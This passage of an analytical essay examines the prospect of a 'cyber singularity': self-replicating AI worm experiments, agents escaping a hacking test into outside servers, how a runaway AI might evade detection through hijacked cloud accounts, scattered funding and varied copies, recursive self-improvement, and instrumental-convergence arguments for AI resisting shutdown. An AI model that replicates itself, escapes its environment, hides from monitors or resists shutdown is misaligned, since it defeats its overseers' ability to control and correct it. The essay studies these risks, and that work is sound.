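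Anthropic's October research tested what happens on ordinary machines. Besides the TV boxes, Anthropic linked eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and released an AI worm on one of them. Nolan reported that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got working copies onto all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the models that struggled had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

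Extending the trend in small models, Anthropic estimated that one could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. It also found that copies learned from notes left by their predecessors. Small models' success at setting up a new model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Anthropic expected such a worm to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take about two months to grow from one device to a million, so defenders would have time to respond that they did not have with Slammer.

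Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' further objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The experiment tested whether a model could spread, not whether it would do so unprompted, so the instruction to spread is not a flaw. The missing passwords are a more serious problem because the agents did not have to break in. If the controlling model ran elsewhere, the experiment was also closer to a botnet directed by an AI than to a model copying itself. Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet shown a small model spreading by itself across household devices.

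A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" and conflicting. Of the two 2025 studies it draws on, it treats RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability and the study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. In the latter, a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but it had access to the target from the start. This assessment covers models that are now well out of date, and the Palisade results would probably change it. But the review is still right in its main criticism that no study has shown an AI replicating for a sustained period while also having to find resources, avoid detection and acquire more computing power.

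Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules while models' measured ability to do it was rising. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects when a model can be released.

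### Amodei's forecast

The best-known warning of an AI takeover of the internet is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It starts from an incident that July in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could do catastrophic harm. Because AI was improving faster and faster, he feared that a swarm able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" might be only six to twelve months away.

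That puts the date between March and September 2027. The essay estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, although the Associated Press reported only "billions". Amodei was describing what a swarm might become able to do if its alignment did not improve. He did not predict a takeover, so an uneventful 2027 would not show that he was wrong, and the warning is hard to test. The clearest test would be to see whether the strongest models of mid-2027 could build and keep control of a very large botnet in a realistic simulation.

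The mechanism is also vague. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to extrapolate from OpenAI's agents, which were in a hacking test with their safety filters turned off. A botnet directed by models in a company's data centre would be dangerous, but the company could switch those models off. For the botnet to persist, the models would have to run somewhere else or leave behind programs that could keep running without them.

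Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, gave the Associated Press a more specific scenario. An AI could run itself on a cloud company's hardware, either by paying for it or by using a customer's account without the customer noticing. Its developer could then no longer turn it off. From there it could hack more machines or find money, for example in Bitcoin. The sequence is coherent, and each step resembles something that researchers have tested separately. But it assumes that the AI can already take its own weights with it, which the Claude and GPT models in Palisade's tests could not do.

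John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought a takeover was unlikely any time soon. He told the Associated Press that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence four months earlier. Thickstun's much stronger objection is that the smartest models need huge data centres, so few places in the world could host them. The models that have copied themselves fit on one or two chips, so the Palisade results do not show that the smartest models could find somewhere to run.

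Other critics disputed what the July incident showed. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the test environment's security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the incident negligence. If they are right, ordinary care would prevent many such escapes. But their criticism has little bearing on how well an escaped AI could survive, because an AI that gets out through negligence is no easier to remove.

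Security professionals who spoke to Sabin were divided too. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti thought thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could be disruptive. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

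Much of this disagreement disappears when damage and persistence are treated separately. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world but left nothing hidden in the machines. A program can also stay on a million neglected devices for years while doing almost nothing. Madduluri's argument that large damage is plausible is therefore compatible with Dhamani's that total control is implausible, but neither settles whether people could remove an AI from the networks.

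CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* traced the worry about uncontrollable AI to a 1951 speech in which the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that machines might one day "take control". Turing was speaking of machines more intelligent than humans, whereas Amodei's swarm would need only hacking skill and computers to run on.

### Detection, payment and scarce chips

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that AI swarms come with "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the model's provider can monitor the swarm and cut it off. Open-weight models remove that control, though somebody still has to provide the computing power. Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open-weight models after its safeguards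 blocked what they were doing.

Cloud companies are therefore the natural place to look for a runaway AI. A self-copying model produces visible signs, including very large file transfers and heavy use of chips, but legitimate AI companies produce the same signs. Air and colleagues also found that their copies were set up differently from one another, so a defender could not rely on one fixed pattern. They conclude that detection is possible in principle but difficult in practice. They compare copying times of 30 to 60 minutes with a median detection time of ten days. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the median comes from ordinary intrusions, most of which do not involve moving a 119-gigabyte file.

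Cloud companies and their customers can also notice an AI running on a hijacked account by looking at the bill. Thirteen chips at the prices above would add roughly $780 to $1,250 a day, which a small firm would soon question but a very large one might miss for a while. A single older chip would add less than $50 a day, so larger and more capable models are the most likely to be noticed this way.

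Payment trails may deter an AI less than they deter people. A criminal who rents servers could be arrested if police trace the payments. An AI copy would at most lose its account with the provider, which would matter little if other copies were running elsewhere. The trail would still help investigators find other machines paid for with the same money, so an AI that kept all its funds in one place would be more vulnerable than one whose copies each funded themselves.

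Thickstun's point about scarce chips was the best objection in late 2026, but it is weaker for smaller models. Epoch AI expects high-end consumer graphics cards to handle models the size of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and there are far more gaming computers than AI data centres. But those computers are often switched off, and their owners tend to notice when games run badly. For a trillion-parameter model, the objection still looks decisive outside professional data centres, unless developers can build a much smaller model with the same ability.

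Defenders would also use AI, generally with larger models, more hardware and the owner's permission to search. Even the smallest model in the table is a 4-gigabyte file, much easier to find than a worm of a few hundred bytes. But these advantages only help on machines that someone is defending. Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their machines, as the Associated Press noted, and many household devices have no one looking after them. An AI confined to such devices could be very hard to remove completely, but it would also be slow and weak, and would have to reach better hardware before it could do what Amodei fears.

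## Whether AI would improve itself at a runaway pace, and when

The amount of hardware a persisting AI needs depends on how good its software is. If researchers could get the same ability from a model one-tenth the size, a system that needs 63 chips today would need six or seven. The self-improvement premise is that AI will make such discoveries itself, and that each will bring the next one sooner. Only the strong version of the argument requires this premise, but most of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement over whether it is true.

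### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued that machines would improve at a runaway pace in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

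This argument is a good reason to expect a series of better machines, but it doesn't establish an explosion because it leaves out how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, each is better than the last but none reaches 200.

Good also set the starting point higher than necessary, because an AI skilled only at AI research could start the loop. The loop also doesn't require a single machine that redesigns itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion that a research process made up of AI tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that pursues goals. The AI companies of 2026 are closer to Drexler's picture than to Good's, since people still direct the research while AI does a growing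 share of it.

### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, for example how much ability it gets out of a fixed amount of hardware. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Both start at 1, and

S = Eʳ

The exponent r is the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software gets more research done per month, so in the model the effort added each month is proportional to software quality, S.

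For S to double, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the time each doubling takes, relative to the last:

2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, this factor is 1 and the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Each doubling is quicker than the last when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1.

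Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the factor is 0.71, so the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2, and the next doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until it is 1,024 times better |
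|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

Any given set of chips can do only so much, so software would improve more slowly as it approached that limit, rather than become infinitely good after 41 months. In practice, a runaway would mean a few years of very fast improvement followed by a plateau, and the level of that plateau would matter as much as the speed of improvement.

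### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulates a more detailed version of the model above, adding a jump in speed when AI takes over the research and a limit on how good the software can get. Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It estimates about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten.

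That range is too wide to settle the question. Progress would slow at the low end, where each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and speed up at the high end, where each takes about 0.6 times as long. According to the follow-up, both papers also draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they aren't independent evidence.

Estimating r is hard because researchers have to measure both software quality and research effort, and AI companies publish little about either. The number of researchers, their budgets and their computing power have also grown together, so it is hard to tell from the data what more thinking alone would have achieved. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the data weak and the models misspecified. It finds suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r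 is high enough for acceleration, and proposes experiments to measure r. One reader replied that it would be better to study the tasks AI would have to take over and what stands in the way, such as the amount of data AI models need in order to learn. That seems partly right, but such a study would show more about when the loop could start than about whether it would speed up.

### When computing power runs short

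AI research involves thinking, writing code, and running experiments, which use a lot of expensive chips. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and coding and five for running experiments. An AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would still need five weeks for the experiments, so however clever it was, it could at most double the pace.

This assumes that better thinking can't make up for fewer experiments, which is probably too strict. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the milder assumption that labour and computing power matter about equally. Research effort is then the square root of their product, so a company with a fixed number of chips needs four times the labour to double its effort. In the growth model, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, instead of 2^(1/r − 1) times.

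This raises the threshold for a runaway from r = 1 to r = 2. At r = 2, software that would have exploded within 41 months now doubles every 12 months indefinitely. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last. Estimates of r that already allow for a fixed supply of chips shouldn't be discounted again. A modest disagreement about how far ideas can replace experiments can therefore determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

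Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if the important discoveries show up only in very large models. Buying more chips would also help, but the factories that make them take years to build.

The need for computing power also affects where a runaway could happen. An AI that had escaped onto a dozen hijacked chips would struggle to run a research programme, while the company it escaped from might have hundreds of thousands of chips. If AI improves itself at a runaway pace, it will almost certainly do so first in a big company's data centres.

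### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion is much too weak for such an extraordinary claim. Growth would have to keep accelerating until machines were far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad finds that the claim's best-known defenders offer mostly loose analogies and assumptions about growth, rather than the strong evidence he thinks it needs.

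Thorstad's most concrete objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is a serious reason for caution when extrapolating from the progress of a young field.

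But the chip figures imply a high r. In just over forty years, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Ideas did become harder to find, but slowly enough that chips would easily have met the condition for a runaway if they could have done the research themselves. People did it instead, and the number of researchers grew by only a few per cent a year. AI software may have a much lower r than chips, so the chip figures don't prove Good right. But refuting the premise by appeal to diminishing returns requires an estimate of how fast they set in.

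Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the things engineers can measure. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their speed doubles, so exponential growth in computing power produces fairly steady gains in play. If software twice as good could do only 1.4 times as much research, the loop would weaken exactly as it does under the compute shortage, and r would again have to exceed 2. This objection is better than the one about ideas because it challenges the assumption that AI supplies effort in proportion to S, and the model has no independent support for that assumption.

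### Walsh's objections

The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised a broader set of doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which Everitt and colleagues summarize along with the replies. Walsh argues that a dog would never play good chess however fast it thought, so faster computers need not become smarter than people. Vinge had said much the same in 1993, but added that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result. AI research largely involves a similar kind of rewiring, and the programs have changed enormously since 1993, along with the hardware. Walsh's point still counts against predictions of superhuman intelligence based on chip speeds alone.

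Walsh also objected that growth can look explosive on one scale and ordinary on another, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. The same problem affects S. This problem matters less for a cyber singularity than for a general one, because defenders can count the machines an AI has taken over or measure how long it takes to enter a network.

Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a special threshold. Everitt and colleagues cite the physicist Max Tegmark's answer that an AGI would be the first form of life able to redesign both its hardware and its software. A simpler answer is that people currently do AI research, so once an AI matches its developers, its owners can add as many developers as they have chips to run copies of it. This would be true even if nothing special happened inside the machine at that level.

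Walsh's remaining objections are that intelligence may have an upper limit, or that self-improvement may be too difficult. Everitt and colleagues consider these arguments far from conclusive. A limit would prevent runaway improvement only if it were close to human intelligence, and it probably isn't. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think a million times faster than a person and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. However, such a machine would spend most of that day waiting for its experiments to finish.

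### What METR found at Anthropic

The first direct evidence in this debate came on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it was given free use of Anthropic's models. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since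 October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 includes both minor and alarming acceleration, so there is considerable uncertainty about the size of the acceleration as well as its cause.

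METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

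Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect, it said, "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. It said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The secrecy is understandable if the evidence would show others how to speed up AI research, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgment for the most important causal claim in the debate.

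The estimate implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that a model's abilities depend on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If the two had contributed equally to past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace while computing power grows as before. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, that would take nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

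Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that self-reports have become more accurate.

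The pace of AI progress could double without continuing to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), concedes that the models Anthropic has released could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly considers the report strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

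Davidson considered each step of the loop in turn. A moderate rise in AI ability had recently led to much more research, which partly answers Thorstad's doubt about the link between the two. The extra research had also doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in chips, which counts against the strictest views of how much compute limits progress. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and some of the gain came from techniques that happened to work well, such as reinforcement learning. Davidson thought that a runaway could "still go either way", which seems a fair reading of a single year's data. Even without a runaway, Davidson expected full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and considered that more than society could handle.

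Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

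### Time horizons

METR's second finding that month was that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months across models from several companies (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software and all with checkable answers.

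If that pace held, 27 hours would become a month of full-time work in nine or ten months, and a working year in just under two years. A constant doubling time, however short, is ordinary exponential growth. In a runaway, the doubling time would keep getting shorter. In 2025 METR measured a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years, and of about four months for the most recent models. The drop from four months to 3.6 is weak evidence that the doubling time is still getting shorter, because the change is small and METR changed the tasks in between.

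The newest tests also include work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving on such tasks, but Epoch AI saw the same weakness in its own staff's work. This weakness matters for the self-improvement loop because someone has to choose which research to pursue. If AI writes all the code but people still make those choices, people become the bottleneck.

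### Who expects what

The boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating its own development during 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later, and their forecasts have changed a lot since.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Much of the forecast relied on METR's time horizons. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses",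 since nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They meant a system so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

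METR's central guesses were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these, the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *AI 2027* had placed this speed-up five months later. The calculation is reasonable, but it carries over all the uncertainty in METR's figures, and the forecasters hadn't seen the redacted evidence. They also wrote the update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

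Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed position three days later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But rapid progress was most likely in work like mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. That progress is therefore better evidence about the coding and optimization parts of AI research than about deciding what to study.

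Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier writing, Erdil argued that progress depends on computing power and experiments as well as on clever researchers, which would make a runaway driven by software alone unlikely. Erdil disagrees widely with the AI Futures Project but still takes seriously the possibility of an explosion within about two years.

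In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. Unlike the bold forecasters, they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect people and organizations to set the pace at which AI affects the world. A hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy regulators before a better model changes much. The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work, which METR's results support.

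Their argument about slow adoption is more convincing for the economy than for cyberspace, because an intruder can use AI to attack a hospital that hasn't adopted it. Slow adoption could even make matters worse if defenders take years to install tools that attackers start using at once.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have a poor record on dates. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No machine had superhuman general intelligence in 2023, but on a generous reading Vinge's prediction did better than Good's, because researchers already had many of the methods behind the systems of 2026.

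| Forecast | Date given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years | Missed, at least on a strict reading |
| Vinge, 1993: the singularity | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005: AGI, then the singularity | About 2029, then 2045 | Open |
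| 21 people at an AGI conference, 2009: superhuman AGI | Median of 2045 | Open |
| Several groups of researchers, about 2012: human-level AGI | Medians of 2040 to 2050 | Open |
| 352 machine-learning researchers, about 2015: AI better than workers at every task | Median of 2061 | Open |

Everitt and colleagues collected the three surveys, in which individual answers ranged from a few years to never. In the 2015 group, Asian researchers expected AGI more than thirty years sooner than North American ones. If experts with the same evidence differ this much by region, their median is a poor measurement. If the forecasts for 2027 to 2030 prove right, the surveys will have been too cautious by decades, the opposite of Good's mistake. Theodore Modis was also too cautious when he calculated in 2002 that the growth of complexity in the universe had probably peaked around 1990, a peak that is hard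 to see in the history of AI.

Companies' own forecasts are for earlier dates. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast and is sceptical of it. With a few months left, AI had reached that level on some problems, but not across all of a scientist's work.

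*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. By November the same group judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, since the first figure averages many measures and the second covers only one. The rest of the scenario depends on that one measure, which is also the least certain.

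The weakest forecast is the one most closely tied to the term "cyber singularity". In the seventh chapter of the dissertation, Priyadarshini looks for the causes of a technological singularity with regression, a method for fitting an equation to data. The equation is meant to predict the calendar year from five quantities: the number of AI papers in the medical database PubMed, the number of machine learning papers there, the amount of computer memory a dollar buys, the number of transistors on a chip, and processor speed.

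These equations can't be used to predict when machine intelligence will pass human intelligence, because none of the data measure machine intelligence. Transistor counts have risen steadily, so someone who knows the count can estimate the year. Cinema ticket prices would also work, even though they don't cause a singularity. Priyadarshini takes the dates from Vinge (2005 to 2030) and Kurzweil (2045) and calculates the corresponding quantities.

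The answer for transistors is between 10⁴³⁷ and 10⁴⁴³ on a single chip. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The cause seems to be a slip with the dates. The equation is

Y^1.1 = −31.8 + 4.29 ln(x)

where x is the number of transistors. It fits real chips well if Y counts years from 1970. For 1971 it gives about 2,100 transistors, and the first commercial microprocessor, released that year, had about 2,300. Priyadarshini instead puts in the full calendar years, such as 2005. With Y counted from 1970, Vinge's window corresponds to between 190 million and 2.4 trillion transistors, which is a sensible forecast about chips and has no bearing on when a singularity would happen.

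The equation for processor speed has the opposite slope, so the singularity would require computers to become almost infinitely slow, though Priyadarshini rates that model the worst of the three. The chapter's preferred equation, based on publications and memory prices, gives no date because endless combinations of the three quantities satisfy it.

### A date for AGI and a date for a cyber singularity

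The strong version of the cyber singularity requires AGI first, but the rest of the scenario might follow years later or never. For example, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 that followed instructions and never left the data centre. A forecast of when AGI will arrive therefore gives only the earliest possible date for the strong version.

The weak version could come before AGI, because it requires only an AI that is hard to remove. Amodei's warning didn't depend on AGI. The timing depends on how capable a model can be while still fitting on unmonitored machines, and on how many of those machines there are. Someone who shares Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation could, without contradiction, expect an AI that nobody can remove from the networks by 2030.

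Self-improvement would still affect the weak version. If AI finds ways to get more ability out of fewer chips, those methods will probably soon reach open-weight models. A model that now needs a rack of servers might then run on a gaming computer.

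## Why people could lose control of such a system

Intelligence and speed alone do not make a system uncontrollable. Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that specialists had missed, and the people who had set the task kept control of its work. A system can also be uncontrollable without intelligence, as the Slammer worm was after its release.

The loss-of-control premise also requires that operators be unable to correct or stop an AI that acts against their wishes. An AI that deletes the wrong files until somebody closes the program doesn't meet this requirement.

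People could lose control of an AI in several ways. It might pursue an aim its operators don't share, such as staying in operation after they have finished with it. It might pursue the aim they gave it, but recklessly, for example by switching off a food company's freezers to cut the electricity bill. Its operators might also be unable to predict what it will do or check what it has done. An unpredictable AI isn't necessarily harmful, but its operators would have little chance of catching a bad aim or a reckless plan in time.

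Stories about "rogue AI" usually suggest an AI with its own aims. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about recklessness.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The best-known argument that people could lose control of an AI starts with a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If its operators switch the AI off, it can no longer serve its goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other machines, because these would help with almost any goal. It would have these reasons even if it weren't hostile, didn't fear death and didn't enjoy power. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very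 different goals lead to the same means, or instruments.

A simple example shows why this might apply to most goals. Suppose an AI can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come first, so staying on is the better choice for nine goals in ten. With 99 other outcomes, it is better for 99 goals in 100. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, in many simplified environments, most goals favour actions that keep options open. Being switched off closes nearly all of those options.

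The main objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. Even if 99 per cent of possible goals favour staying on, training might reliably produce goals from the other 1 per cent. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), against the related claim that training would probably produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They noted that the same kind of counting would imply that neural networks can't learn. Most rules that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new ones, yet trained networks often get new examples right because training favours some rules over others.

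Many goals also give an AI little reason to seize anything. An AI that has to sort a mailbox by noon would gain almost nothing from a second data centre, and trying to take one over would probably get it switched off sooner.

The objection succeeds against the claim that nearly any advanced AI would resist shutdown. But it doesn't show that developers will get the goals they intend, and a goal that includes accepting shutdown is hard to write down. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an AI. If being switched off is worth 0, the AI has a reason to prevent it, but if being switched off is worth 20, the AI has a reason to misbehave until somebody switches it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examined a way of keeping the two values equal and found that the AI would then have no reason to keep the switch working.

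If an AI plans well and has a long-running goal that doesn't include accepting shutdown, it would have a reason to resist being shut down. Finding out how often training produces such an AI requires experiments, because counting the possible goals an AI could have doesn't settle it.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real outside systems during tests of their hacking skill. In all of these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ordinary users' models have.

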